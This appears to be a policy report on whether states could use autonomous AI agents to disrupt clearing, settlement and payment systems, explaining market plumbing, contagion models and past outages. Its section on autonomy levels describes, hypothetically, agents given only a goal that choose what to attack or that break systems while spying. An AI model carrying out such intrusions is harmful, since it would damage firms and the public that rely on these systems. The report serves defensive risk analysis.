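# Could states use autonomous AI agents to disrupt financial market infrastructure?

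## How trades are quoted, cleared and settled

Financial market infrastructure (FMI) is the set of shared systems through which many firms clear, settle or record payments and trades. A broker's customer sees a price on a screen and, a moment later, a confirmation of the trade. A handful of institutions check the trade, guarantee it, and transfer the security to the buyer and the money to the seller. Banks, brokers and governments rely on the same few systems, and officials have worried for years that a hostile state might attack them. A newer question is how plausible it is that a state would use AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out long computer tasks with little human help, to disrupt these systems.

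The five official types of financial market infrastructure (FMI) are payment systems, central securities depositories, securities settlement systems, central counterparties and trade repositories, which keep records of trades, chiefly in derivatives. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which clears American share trades, gives this list in its *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026). The list comes from the two international committees that issued the Principles for financial market infrastructures, the standards that supervisors apply to these systems. It doesn't include quotation systems, which collect and publish a market's current prices, though trading also depends on them.

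### One share trade, one bond trade

Suppose an investor wants to buy 1,000 shares of a large American company and sees a price of $50. That price comes from a quotation system. Each exchange keeps a book of traders' orders and sends its best bid (the highest price a buyer will pay) and best offer (the lowest a seller will take) to a central processor, which publishes the best of these for the whole market. The investor's broker sends an order to an exchange, which matches it with an order to sell. No shares or money have changed hands yet, but there is now a contract under which one broker owes 1,000 shares and the other owes $50,000.

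The exchange passes the trade to NSCC, a central counterparty (CCP), which is a clearing house that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. From then on, neither broker depends on the other staying solvent. The TRADE's *National Securities Clearing Corporation goes live with 24/5 clearing* reports that NSCC recently extended its hours, which now run from 8pm on Sunday to 8pm on Friday, New York time, and that it guarantees each trade immediately.

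Settlement, the final transfer of shares and money, happens on the next business day. The shares exist as electronic entries at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the American securities depository, which takes 1,000 shares from the selling side's account and adds them to the buying side's. DTC delivers securities to a firm only if it charges the firm's account a matching amount, an arrangement called delivery versus payment. According to a notice in the Federal Register, DTC also caps each firm's net debt to it, based partly on DTC's own liquid resources and partly on a limit that applies through the firm's settlement bank. At the end of the day, the settlement banks pay or collect one net sum for each firm through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Money at the central bank carries no risk that the bank holding it will fail, so the payment is final.

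US government bonds, or Treasuries, have no central exchange and no consolidated quote. Dealers are banks and brokers that stand ready to buy and sell, and they show one another prices on electronic platforms. If one dealer buys $50 million of ten-year notes from another, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) can clear the trade, as NSCC does for shares. On the next business day, the notes move between banks' securities accounts at the Federal Reserve, and the money moves in the same step. The Federal Reserve is both the depository and the payment system for these trades, so DTC is not involved.

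Other countries divide the work differently. In the euro area, the central banks run a common platform on which many national depositories settle trades. But in every country, institutions publish prices, stand between the parties to a trade, and record who owns what, and the cash usually ends up in accounts at a central bank.

### Netting, margin and the default fund

Clearing covers everything between a trade and its settlement: confirming the details, netting the debts and guarding against default. If firm A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80, netting leaves A owing 20 in total and B and C due 10 each.

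| Firm | Must pay | Should receive | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | pays 20 |
| B | 90 | 100 | receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | receives 10 |

Without a CCP, the three firms have to send one another a total of 270. If a CCP is the counterparty to all three debts, it collects 20 from A and pays 10 each to B and C. Each firm ends up with the same amount of money either way, but with the CCP they need far less cash to settle their debts.

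Netting greatly reduces the amount that the market as a whole has to settle. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) puts the netting rate for American shares at 98.65% in April 2026, so about $1.35 of every $100 traded remained to settle. (DTCC, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, is the user-owned parent of NSCC, FICC and DTC.) The busiest day in DTCC's annual report for 2025 was 9 April of that year, when NSCC cleared 545 million transactions worth $5.55 trillion. A netting rate of 98.6% would leave roughly $78 billion of that to settle.

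The CCP takes on a risk in return for these savings. Suppose the broker who bought the 1,000 shares at $50 fails before settlement, and the price drops to $46. The CCP must still pay the seller $50,000 for the shares, then sells them for $46,000 and loses $4,000. Each member deposits collateral, called margin, in advance to cover losses like this. If the failed broker had deposited $3,000, the CCP is still $1,000 short. It usually covers the rest with some of its own capital first, and then with a default fund that all the members have paid into.

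Many CCPs keep margin separate from the default fund, but NSCC and FICC combine them. According to an NSCC rule filing in the Federal Register, each member's deposit serves as its margin, and all the deposits together form the Clearing Fund, which NSCC can draw on when a defaulter's own deposit runs out. DTCC's *Public Quantitative Disclosures for Central Counterparties* (2026) lists required deposits on 30 June 2026 of $27.6 billion at NSCC and $65.2 billion at FICC's government securities division. The companies' own first contribution to a loss is much smaller, at $142 million for NSCC and $117 million for FICC.

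At a minimum, these funds must be able to cover the failure of the single member that would cause the largest loss in "extreme but plausible" markets. DTCC ran that test on the government securities division over the year to June 2026. The division had enough resources to cover the estimated loss on every day, including the day that strained its resources most, when the loss was $2.6 billion beyond the failed member's margin.

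These are strong protections against a member that cannot pay. They help little when every member has the money but the CCP cannot work out who owes what, because a default fund cannot restart a computer system or reconstruct a record.

### Why so few systems do so much

According to DTCC (2026), the company processed transactions worth $4.7 quadrillion in 2025 and holds about 90% of all US securities in safekeeping. The transaction figure measures turnover, so it can count the same bond many times if the bond is used as security for a series of overnight loans. It is still a fair measure of how much work the systems do in a year.

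NSCC handled an average of about 355 million transactions a day in April 2026, by DTCC's count. FICC's government securities division cleared about $11.9 trillion a day in the second quarter, but DTCC counts both sides of each trade in that total, so the trades were worth about half as much. The division had 155 members at the end of June and NSCC had 152. Every other investor reaches the system through one of these members, either directly or through other firms. DTCC also runs a repository for derivatives, and by its own estimate over 80% of the world's reported derivatives transactions go through it.

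Netting explains much of this concentration. If the three firms in the earlier example cleared the debt from A to B at one CCP and the other two debts at a second, the first CCP would have nothing to offset and would collect 100 from A. The second would collect 90 from B, and pay 80 to A and 10 to C. The firms would have to find 190 in total, instead of the 20 needed with a single CCP. Margin works similarly, because a member whose gains and losses tend to cancel out can deposit less if one CCP clears all its positions. So each firm has a reason to clear where the others already clear, and a market drifts towards one provider even if no one requires it.

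Depositories concentrate for a more legal reason. In practice, a broker or bank shows that it holds a share through an entry at DTC. If there were two registers of the same shares, disputes would soon arise over which one was right.

The same features make the systems hard to replace. A substitute would need the records of open trades, a connection to every member, rules that a court would uphold in a bankruptcy, a fund of deposits, and a licence. These can't be put in place within hours, so operators plan to repair the system they have. DTCC says it aims to have its core clearing systems working again within two hours of a disruption, a target known as the recovery time objective.

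### The Treasury clearing mandate

American regulators are deliberately sending more trades to CCPs. In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule requiring clearing agencies for Treasuries to have policies that make their direct members submit all "eligible secondary market transactions" for clearing. The rule covers cash trades (outright purchases and sales) with certain counterparties, such as other dealers, and repurchase agreements (repos). In a repo, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, which makes the deal a loan with the security as collateral.

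The SEC has postponed the deadlines once, in 2025, by a year, to 31 December 2026 for cash trades and 30 June 2027 for repo. Its *Treasury Clearing Implementation* page still listed those dates after the page's review in September 2026.

Most of the move to central clearing has already happened for cash Treasury trades. According to a survey reported in Markets Media's *Market Makes Substantial Progress in Implementing Treasury Clearing*, FICC was already clearing over $1.2 trillion of these trades, and members estimated that another $300–400 billion a day had yet to move.

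Repo is the larger part, and its clearing is less uniform. Finadium's *OFR sizes US repo market at $12.6 trillion for Q3 2025* reports an estimate of the whole market's daily size by the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a research office within the US Treasury. Of that $12.6 trillion, FICC cleared $4.4 trillion, another $3.1 trillion settled on a platform run by the bank BNY, and $5.0 trillion passed directly between firms with no CCP. DTCC describes itself as clearing and settling "nearly the entirety" of the US share and Treasury markets, but a good deal of lending against Treasuries still happens elsewhere.

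How much of the $5.0 trillion will move is uncertain. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*, cites an OFR estimate that about $1.5 trillion will, because much of the rest is backed by other collateral or is between companies in the same group. If all of that went to FICC, it would add about a third to the repo that FICC clears today.

The SEC also narrowed the rule slightly on 30 October 2026, when it exempted some repo between a clearing member and its affiliates and some repo with non-US counterparties, as EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026) reports. By Gayed's reading of the order, a firm with more than $5 billion of such foreign repo may at first leave uncleared up to 25% of the combined total of its cleared repo and the exempt trades, and up to 10% after June 2030. The firm would therefore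 need at least $3 of cleared repo for every $1 of exempt repo at first, and at least $9 after June 2030.

The mandate should make the market safer if a dealer fails, because more trades will have margin behind them and a CCP to complete them. But it also raises the number of firms affected if a CCP stops operating. PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks Input on Flexible Rules for U.S. Treasury Trade Clearing* reports that a trade association made a similar point when it asked for the affiliate exemption, saying that more clearing between affiliates could raise the systemic importance of the clearing agencies. The association had an interest in getting the exemption, but the point holds regardless. SEC staff have published answers on what firms should do if a Treasury clearing agency is unavailable.

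Competition may make Treasury clearing slightly less concentrated. The SEC now counts three clearing agencies for Treasuries: FICC, CME Securities Clearing and ICE Clear Credit. CME planned to open its service on 7 December 2026, subject to approvals, almost three years after the SEC adopted its Treasury clearing rule. A second or third CCP gives firms an alternative, but firms that split their trades among CCPs can net fewer of them against each other.

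### What counts as disruption

An intruder in one of these systems may have any of four aims. The first is to steal money, typically by sending payment orders that look genuine. The second is to spy, for example on who holds what or who is paying whom. The third is to stop a system from working (an availability attack). The fourth is to alter records or data so that people can no longer trust them (an integrity attack).

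This report counts only availability and integrity attacks as disruption, because they stop thousands of firms from learning a price, completing a trade or proving what they own. Theft and espionage can do great damage to their victims, but both depend on the system continuing to work. A thief cannot use stolen money until the transfer settles, and a spy wants to keep collecting records.

In the netting example, an availability attack would leave A, B and C knowing roughly what they owed or were owed but unable to pay. An integrity attack might change C's recorded debt from 80 to 8. That would alter what A pays and what C receives, and nobody could rely on either net figure until someone had checked it against the original debts.

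Real cases do not always fit these categories. The criminals whose ransomware struck the New York brokerage of the Chinese bank ICBC in 2023 presumably wanted money, but the effect was that of an availability attack. A forged payment is also a false record, though usually one among millions of true ones. A spy's access could later be used for sabotage, so finding an intruder who has not disrupted anything does not establish the intruder's purpose.

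The size of a disruption also matters, because markets tolerate some failure. DTCC reports that the fail rate at NSCC, which covers securities not delivered when due, was 2.14% in April 2026, and nobody treated that as an emergency. Even the delay in final settlement from 29 to 30 June 2026, which DTCC attributes to two erroneous transactions, was only an operational failure. Systemic risk is the much more serious risk that one failure spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. A state could disrupt a market without coming close to causing a systemic failure, and might prefer to do so.

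### Degrees of autonomy and of state direction

AI systems used in cyberattacks can have four levels of autonomy. At the first, a human intruder uses an AI tool for tasks such as translating a document or drafting a short program, and does the rest by hand. At the second, the AI system acts on the target's computers itself but waits for a person to approve each step. At the third, a person chooses the target and reviews a few decisions, while the system plans and carries out the many steps between them. At the fourth, the agent is given only a goal and decides what to attack, how, and when to stop. The term "autonomous agent" fits the third and fourth levels, where the system does the planning and people make at most occasional decisions. At the first two levels, AI may speed up the work a great deal, but the operation still needs skilled staff at every stage.

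State direction is a matter of degree. The clearest case is an operation by officers of a military or intelligence service. A contractor or criminal gang that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, is also state-directed. A gang that a government only shelters is not, and neither are patriotic volunteers whose attack a minister later praises. Many cases fall in between, involving hints, favours or officials who take second jobs.

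The two scales are independent. An officer who gives an agent a goal and then breaks off contact has still directed the operation, even though no human picked the target. An agent that accidentally breaks something while spying is harder to classify, because the state directed the intrusion but did not intend the disruption. Firms unable to settle their trades could not quickly tell whether the disruption was intended.

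An attack is plausible only if one state has the capability, motive and opportunity at the same time. Capability means that agents can do the work reliably enough for a government to depend on them in a serious operation. Motive means that the government expects to gain more than it loses, including from retaliation and from entanglement, which is its own exposure to the harm its attack would cause. Opportunity means that it can reach a system, and that the system would stay down or untrustworthy long enough to matter. A government with excellent agents may hold too many dollar assets to want American settlement to fail. Another may have little left to lose in Western markets but lack the agents, or find that the operator repairs the damage too quickly for the attack to matter.

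## Models of how a failure spreads

No state is known to have disabled a large clearing or settlement system, so economists have had to model how far the damage would spread. They take records of real payments, suppose that one bank stops working, and calculate which others run short of cash. Much of this work concerns payments between banks, because central banks have good data on them. It matters for securities too, since share and bond trades also end in a payment.

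### Three banks and 30 of cash

Suppose bank A owes B 30, B owes C 30, and C owes A 30. Each holds 10 in its account at the central bank. With no CCP to net the debts, each bank has to pay in full.

On a normal day, the banks settle all 90 of debt by passing the 30 of cash around the circle. A pays B 10. B then has 20 and pays it to C, and C then has 30 and pays it to A. A pays B the remaining 20, B pays C the remaining 10, and every bank ends the day with the 10 it started with.

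Now suppose A can receive payments but cannot send them. B pays C the 10 it has, and C pays A 20. Payments then stop, with only 30 settled and all the cash in A's account. B and C have run out of cash, but neither is insolvent, because B still owes C 20 but is due 30 from A, and C still owes A 10 but is due 20 from B.

If the central bank lends B 20, B can pay C in full. C can then pay A the last 10 it owes, so the loan settles another 30 in payments. When A's computers work again, A pays B 30, B repays the loan, and each bank has 10 again.

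The result is worse if the banks are nervous. If B sees that A's money hasn't arrived and keeps its own 10, C can pay A only the 10 that C already had. If C also keeps its cash, nothing settles.

| What happens | A pays B | B pays C | C pays A | Settled, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pay | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| A cannot send | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A cannot send, central bank lends B 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
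| A cannot send, B keeps its cash | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A cannot send, B and C keep their cash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The New York Fed study

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, ran a similar experiment on real payments. They estimate that an attack on one of the five most active US banks would impair 31% of the network on average. The May 2021 revision of their working paper, first released by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2020 under the same title, explains the method in detail, though some of its figures may differ from the final ones.

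The data come from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018. For each day of that year, the simulation removed every payment that one large bank had sent, left the other payments unchanged, and recalculated each bank's closing balance.

The attacked bank keeps receiving money because Fedwire payments don't depend on the receiver's computers. The Federal Reserve completes a payment by changing both banks' balances in its own books when it gets the sender's request. The attacked bank's balance can therefore keep rising while its staff can't see or spend it. The paper calls such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

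They count another bank as impaired if its balance at the close is more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. For example, if a bank's closing balance averages $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, its threshold is $8 billion. If the missing payments leave it with $7 billion, it counts as impaired. An impaired bank is unusually short of cash, but it has not failed and may still be able to pay everything it owes.

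The percentage also depends heavily on large banks. In the 2021 revision, Eisenbach and colleagues found that only about 6% of institutions became impaired, but these held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The final version lowered the 38% to 31%, so the estimate is sensitive to modelling choices. The estimate also leaves out about half of Fedwire's participants, which account for roughly a quarter of the payments. Eisenbach and colleagues think this makes their figure too low, if anything.

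A shortage of cash becomes a loss only if the missing money never arrives, which might happen if an attack permanently damaged a bank's records. In a model of this scenario, about one impaired bank in twenty was missing payments worth at least 37% of its tier-1 capital, a bank's main cushion against losses.

### When banks hold on to their cash

The basic simulation assumes that every other bank keeps paying as usual. The Money and Banking blog post *cyber risk financial stability and the payments system* argues that this is extremely unlikely even for a single day, because banks that suspect a problem will hoard liquidity, which makes sense for each bank but harms them collectively.

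Eisenbach and colleagues ran a second simulation to allow for this. Each bank tracks the gap between the payments it has sent and received that day. If the gap grows larger than it ever was in 2018, the bank stops sending payments for the rest of the day. That widens the gap at the banks it would have paid, and some of them stop too.

In the 2021 revision, hoarding raised the share of the network that was impaired by only about 1%. In the final version, however, the payments that banks fail to make can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. The three-bank example shows how both results can be true. When B and C keep their cash, each ends the day with its usual 10 and looks healthy, although no bank has paid another. The number of impaired banks is therefore a poor measure of the damage a panic does.

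The comparison with GDP also needs care. US output in 2018 was about $20.6 trillion, or roughly $80 billion for each day that Fedwire was open. Two and a half times that is about $200 billion, only about 7% of the payments on an ordinary day. Much of it is payments that the attacked bank itself would have sent. The part due to hoarding averaged about three-quarters of a day's GDP, or some $60 billion, in the 2021 revision.

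Most of those hoarded payments were transfers between banks, such as loans, rather than payments from customers to suppliers. The paper notes that a back-up system might handle such transfers fairly easily, but that a good deal of other business may depend on them. It does not estimate lost output because the purpose of each payment was unknown.

If banks knew which bank had broken down, they might stop paying that one but keep paying the rest, which would keep cash in circulation. In the example, C would keep the 20 it was about to send to A and could use it to pay anyone else it owed. But a firm waiting for its money can't tell whether a bank is under attack or hoarding, so whether banks react sensibly depends a lot on how soon someone they trust tells them who is affected.

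### Cyber runs

A cyberattack may also frighten a bank's customers into withdrawing their money. Duffie and Younger (2019), in *Cyber Runs*, considered what would happen if large depositors rushed to do so. Depositors in a cyber run fear losing access to their money, rather than the insolvency they fear in an ordinary run. A company that has to pay wages on Friday therefore has a reason to move its money out of even a sound bank. News of an attack on one bank also makes an attack on another seem more likely, so that bank's depositors may leave as well, if only because they expect others to.

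Duffie and Younger studied twelve large US banks, which together held more than $2.8 trillion of deposits from companies and institutions in late 2018. They compared a typical large bank's liquid assets (cash at the Federal Reserve and easily sold bonds) with three rates of withdrawal over 30 days.

| Scenario | Deposits withdrawn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing liquidity rule | about 24% | enough liquid assets |
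| Adverse cyber run | 50% | enough liquid assets |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | moderate shortfall |

The bank could cover the shortfall in the severe case by borrowing against its bonds, either in the repo market or from the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger conclude that large banks could survive a fairly extreme run. They describe their assumptions as crude, and the speed of withdrawals is guesswork. The nearest precedent is from 2008, when institutions withdrew more than 10% a day from some money market funds after Lehman Brothers failed. Duffie and Younger suspect that a cyber run could be faster. They also note that repo lenders might avoid an attacked bank, even if it had good collateral, because they feared their cash would be frozen.

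Eisenbach and colleagues argue that an attack might dampen the run on the bank it hits. People run on a bank because the first to arrive get their money, but a bank that cannot send payments pays nobody, so depositors gain less from being early. Meanwhile, depositors might leave healthy banks that can still pay them.

Duffie and Younger's more troubling conclusion is that all the large banks could survive and payments could still slow enough to hurt the economy. Depositors would probably move to money market funds that hold government debt. These funds had about $2.3 trillion at the time and could find enough safe assets to buy, though perhaps not quickly. But they cannot replace bank accounts, because they have no direct connection to the payment system and cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve during the day. About $1.8 trillion of the deposits in the study were held for daily business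 such as payroll and settling trades.

Duffie and Younger suggest an "emergency payment node", a bank that would open only when the payment system was in trouble. It would hold only deposits at the Federal Reserve and would carry payments among banks, securities dealers and money market funds. Such a bank would be expensive to keep ready, and it would be so safe that it could speed up a run on other banks. To reduce that risk, they suggest paying no interest on its accounts and limiting their opening balances.

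### From an operational failure to a financial one

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) divides a cyber crisis into four stages: context, shock, amplification and systemic event. The context is the state of the system beforehand, including its weaknesses. The shock is the immediate damage, and amplification is whatever makes that damage grow. The crisis becomes a systemic event when the system can no longer absorb the losses or the disruption.

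In the ESRB's view, whether an incident gets that far depends largely on confidence. Finadium's *ESRB publishes report on systemic cyberattacks* describes the tipping point as the moment when important institutions stop lending because they are unwilling, rather than technically unable, to continue. Of the three banks, A is unable to pay, which an engineer can fix, while B and C are unwilling and will resume paying only when they expect others to pay them.

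The ESRB is most concerned about shocks that destroy, encrypt or alter data about value, such as account balances. Suppose an attacker changes A's record of its debt to B from 30 to 3, while B's books still show 30. Until someone establishes which record is right, neither B nor any bank considering lending to it knows whether B is short of cash for a day or has lost 27 for good. Cash can cover the shortfall after an availability attack, which leaves the debts intact, but an integrity attack can make people doubt what is owed.

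The ESRB based this view on historical and hypothetical scenarios, which cannot show how much a given attack would reduce confidence. Still, its argument is consistent with the New York Fed simulations, in which hoarding stops payments at banks with no technical fault.

In *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022), the ESRB calls on authorities to adapt macroprudential policy, the rules meant to protect the whole system and not just single firms, and to develop better monitoring and stress tests of cyber resilience. According to Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience*, the 2022 work also laid the basis for "systemic impact tolerance objectives", levels of disruption beyond which authorities may need to step in. For example, a payment system might have a limit on the share of a day's payments that can remain unsettled at the close. In the same month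 as its 2022 report, the ESRB (2022) recommended an EU-wide framework for coordinating the response to a major incident, again citing the danger to confidence.

### What central bank lending can fix

A shortage of cash is the problem central banks are best placed to solve, because they can create more of it. But the shortfall could be large. In the 2021 revision, the average shortfall across impaired banks grew from $122 billion after one day to about $1 trillion after five, or roughly 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. By the fifth day, impaired banks held almost 60% of assets. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeated the exercise with payments from 2020 and found that the shortfall rose from $160 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion.

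The shortfall grows more than fivefold in five days partly because banks use up their own cash first. If A, B and C ran up the same debts every day while A stayed down, B would have to borrow 20 on the first day, after using 10 of its own, and 30 on each later day. By the fifth day it would have borrowed 140, seven times the first loan.

Duffie and Younger recall two precedents on a smaller scale. The Federal Reserve lent one bank $23 billion after a software failure in 1985, and it provided ample cash after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some indirect evidence also comes from March 2020, when the Federal Reserve put large sums into markets because of the pandemic. In the 2025 paper, the estimated damage from a hypothetical attack began to fall at about the same time. Eisenbach and colleagues attribute this to banks holding more cash, which makes them better able to withstand a missing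 payment.

But lending has limits. Banks need collateral to borrow, and they tend to treat the Federal Reserve's emergency loans as a last resort, partly because borrowing carries a stigma. US law also prevents the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to an individual securities dealer, although the Fed can set up a programme for many dealers at once. The borrower also has to spend the money. If B borrowed 20 and kept it, nothing more would settle. Acharya and Rajan (2022) argue in *Liquidity, Liquidity Everywhere, Not a Drop to Use*, which is not about cyberattacks, that banks with spare reserves may hoard them under stress, so new central bank money helps less than expected.

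A loan also cannot repair damaged records. For that case, Eisenbach and colleagues mention a bank holiday, which would give banks time to restore their systems. Regulators could also temporarily suspend liquidity requirements, so that a bank low on cash for technical reasons would not appear to be failing. They could publicly certify that certain banks were unaffected, which would address the hoarding directly.

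### Manual payments and a later closing time

The New York Fed study acknowledges that its harshest assumption, that the attacked bank can send no payments, is extreme. Banks have fallback procedures, and even a few payments sent that way can let other banks pay much more. If A could send B 10 manually, B could pay C 20 and C could pay A 30, doubling the total settled from 30 to 60.

Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, found that continuity plans more than halved the effect of a real multiday attack on a banking technology provider. Manual procedures would help less after an integrity attack, since staff cannot enter payments if they don't know which ones are due.

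A later closing time could also help. The New York Fed study assesses each bank by its balance at the end of the Fedwire day, which in 2018 was 6:30pm in New York. If the Federal Reserve kept the system open until A recovered that evening, A could send its 30 and the whole circle would settle. An outage of a few hours might then not affect the closing balances. Staying open late would not help in an outage of several days, when the estimated shortfalls are largest.

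### Where AI agents would enter

All of these calculations start after the attack has succeeded, so they are the same whether a person or a program caused the outage. Eisenbach and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that they do not consider how likely an attack is. AI agents would matter mainly by changing how often attacks succeed, how many firms they reach and how long repairs take. Defenders can use agents too, which might make repairs faster.

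Two American working papers from February 2026 also cover the stage before a failure spreads. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026) combines financial, economic, cyber and network data on thousands of financial institutions and technology firms into an index of the system's vulnerability. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding* (Khan, Paddrik and Karunamuni, 2026) matches repo transactions with ratings of each firm's cybersecurity to study how well the repo market would withstand outages. If AI made firms easier to break into, measures like these might reflect that, provided the ratings kept pace with what attackers could do.

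*Cybersecurity and financial stability* presents a theoretical model that links banks' spending on security to bank runs. When banks share computer systems, one bank's spending also protects the others, so each has a reason to spend too little. Regulators should concentrate on the most vulnerable banks if the safety of the shared system depends on its least protected member, and on the most capable banks if it depends on its most capable member.

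## Outages and criminal attacks on market infrastructure

The models described above start with a bank that cannot send payments and rely on assumptions about how everyone else will react. Real outages provide evidence about some of those reactions. Staff look for the fault, move to a backup site or do the work by hand, while traders go elsewhere or wait. The table lists five accidents and two criminal attacks. Nobody has shown that a state was responsible for any of them.

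| Incident | Cause | Duration | What stopped | Fallback | Market effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-listed shares, August 2013 | Software flaw | About 3 hours | Consolidated quotes, then all trading in these shares | Backup did not take over | No trading until late afternoon |
| Nasdaq data feeds, October 2026 | Network fault | About 3 hours | Part of the price data from three exchanges | Separate feed from Chicago | Trading reportedly continued |
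| CME, November 2025 | Data centre cooling failure | Nearly 11 hours | Futures and options trading, a currency platform | Other venues, direct trades with banks | Much higher trading costs |
| Euro area's T2 and T2S, February 2025 | Faulty hardware | 8 to 10 hours | Large payments, securities settlement | Manual channel, then a backup site | Late trades, wages and benefits |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | Hours to days | Windows computers at many firms | Repair by hand | Major exchanges kept trading |
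| ION, January 2023 | Ransomware | Days | Software for processing derivatives trades | Manual processing | Delays at brokers |
| ICBC Financial Services, November 2023 | Ransomware | Days | One firm's Treasury settlement | Manual settlement, other banks | A jump in failed deliveries |

### When share prices stop

On 22 August 2013, the central processor for Nasdaq-listed shares stopped publishing quotes. Exchanges could still have matched orders, but investors would have had no common price to compare them with, so Nasdaq, which ran the processor, halted trading in all of these shares, on other exchanges as well as its own. Nasdaq said that day that it had solved the technical problem within 30 minutes (NASDAQ OMX, 2013). The halt lasted about three hours because exchanges, regulators and trading firms then had to agree on how to reopen.

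A flaw prevented Nasdaq's backup from taking over, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*. White (2013), then chair of the SEC, called the interruption serious in *Statement on Nasdaq Trading Interruption*, even though it ended before the market closed. She promised to press ahead with new rules for exchanges' technology.

Nasdaq had another problem with price data on 15 October 2026, with a much milder result. From 11:27am New York time, a network fault at its data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, caused intermittent gaps in the data from its three American share exchanges. According to KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*, the fault affected both the main and secondary feeds because both came from Carteret. Nasdaq told clients to switch to a feed from Chicago, which still worked, and to request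 any data they had missed.

Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that Nasdaq declared the problem over at 2:25pm and that its spokesperson said trading had not been affected. The spokesperson was referring to Nasdaq's exchanges, and some clients may still have held back orders while their data had gaps. Both outages lasted about three hours, but only the 2013 one stopped the market. In 2026 the data had gaps but did not disappear, and clients had another source in a different city.

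### Eleven hours without CME

CME Group runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Many traders who never buy futures still watch futures prices, which are a good guide to the current value of a bond, a currency or a barrel of oil.

At 9:41pm New York time on 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving Day, CME emailed clients that its markets had halted. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that cooling had failed at the data centre that houses CME's computers, and that the temperature inside had passed 38°C. CME had sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents space there.

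CyrusOne later blamed human error. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), workers had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and CME said the first repair attempts made matters worse. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential report in which CyrusOne first told clients of a problem at 4:19am Chicago time, more than 16 hours before the halt.

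CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it, because the information it had suggested the outage would be short. Moving an exchange takes time and can go wrong, so waiting is reasonable if a repair is an hour away. This repair took longer, and futures trading did not resume until 7:30 the next morning, Chicago time.

The halt also disrupted clearing, because CME runs a CCP. Some firms that clear trades for others had to refuse business (Clancy, 2025, *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*). CME took more than eight hours to give its first update on term SOFR, a set of benchmark interest rates used in loan contracts, according to The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX’s case, BofA says*. The trading platform Tradeweb regained its full connection to CME's clearing service for swaps by 2:10pm London time, shortly after futures reopened.

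The best evidence on the market effect comes from currencies, which people also trade on other platforms and directly with banks. In *How resilient are decentralised markets?*, a study for the Swiss National Bank, Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026) found that currency trading continued elsewhere during the outage but became considerably more expensive, mainly because futures prices were missing. Banks could still quote a price for euros, but they had less information to base it on, so they allowed a wider margin for error.

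The spread between the buying and selling price of euros in dollars grew to between three and eight times its normal width that night, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. A firm that usually loses $100 to the spread on a large trade would have lost $300 to $800. Gold spreads were briefly more than 20 times their normal width, according to Finance Magnates' *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’*.

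Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank strategist, wrote to clients that the outage "hasn't really been noticed!" (Fortune, 2025). Much of Wall Street was on holiday, so few American firms needed to trade, and those that did paid more. The outage is therefore good evidence that trading can move to other venues, but weaker evidence of how much those venues could absorb. Conditions did not return to normal as soon as CME reopened. Doherty and colleagues found that some market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, stayed away until they could be sure that CME had fixed the fault.

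### The euro area's payment system

The euro area's central banks run two linked systems, T2 for large payments between banks and T2S for settling securities trades. Both failed on 27 February 2025. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives the official start times of the problems in *On the treatment of settlement fails*: 8:07am Frankfurt time for T2S and 10:15am for T2.

Staff at first thought that the fault was an error in the database the two systems share, according to a Reuters reconstruction carried by TimesLIVE (2025). Moving to the backup would have copied any such error, because the backup holds the same data, so they kept the systems offline and searched through transactions for the mistake. The data contained no error, and in the afternoon they traced the problem to a defective piece of hardware. They began moving to the backup shortly before 4pm, and settlement resumed at 6pm.

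T2S was therefore out for almost ten hours and T2 for just under eight, which probably explains why press reports differ on how long the outage lasted. An official at the European Central Bank (ECB) told Reuters that the faulty hardware had several backups and that the bank was still investigating why they had not taken over.

At 11:30am the central banks opened an emergency channel for critical payments, such as margin calls and payments involving other currencies. Staff had to submit each payment manually, and only a few dozen went through. The two systems normally handle hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. The channel was more useful than the low count suggests, because it was meant to stop the disruption from spreading to CCPs and other currencies, but it could not have replaced T2 for long.

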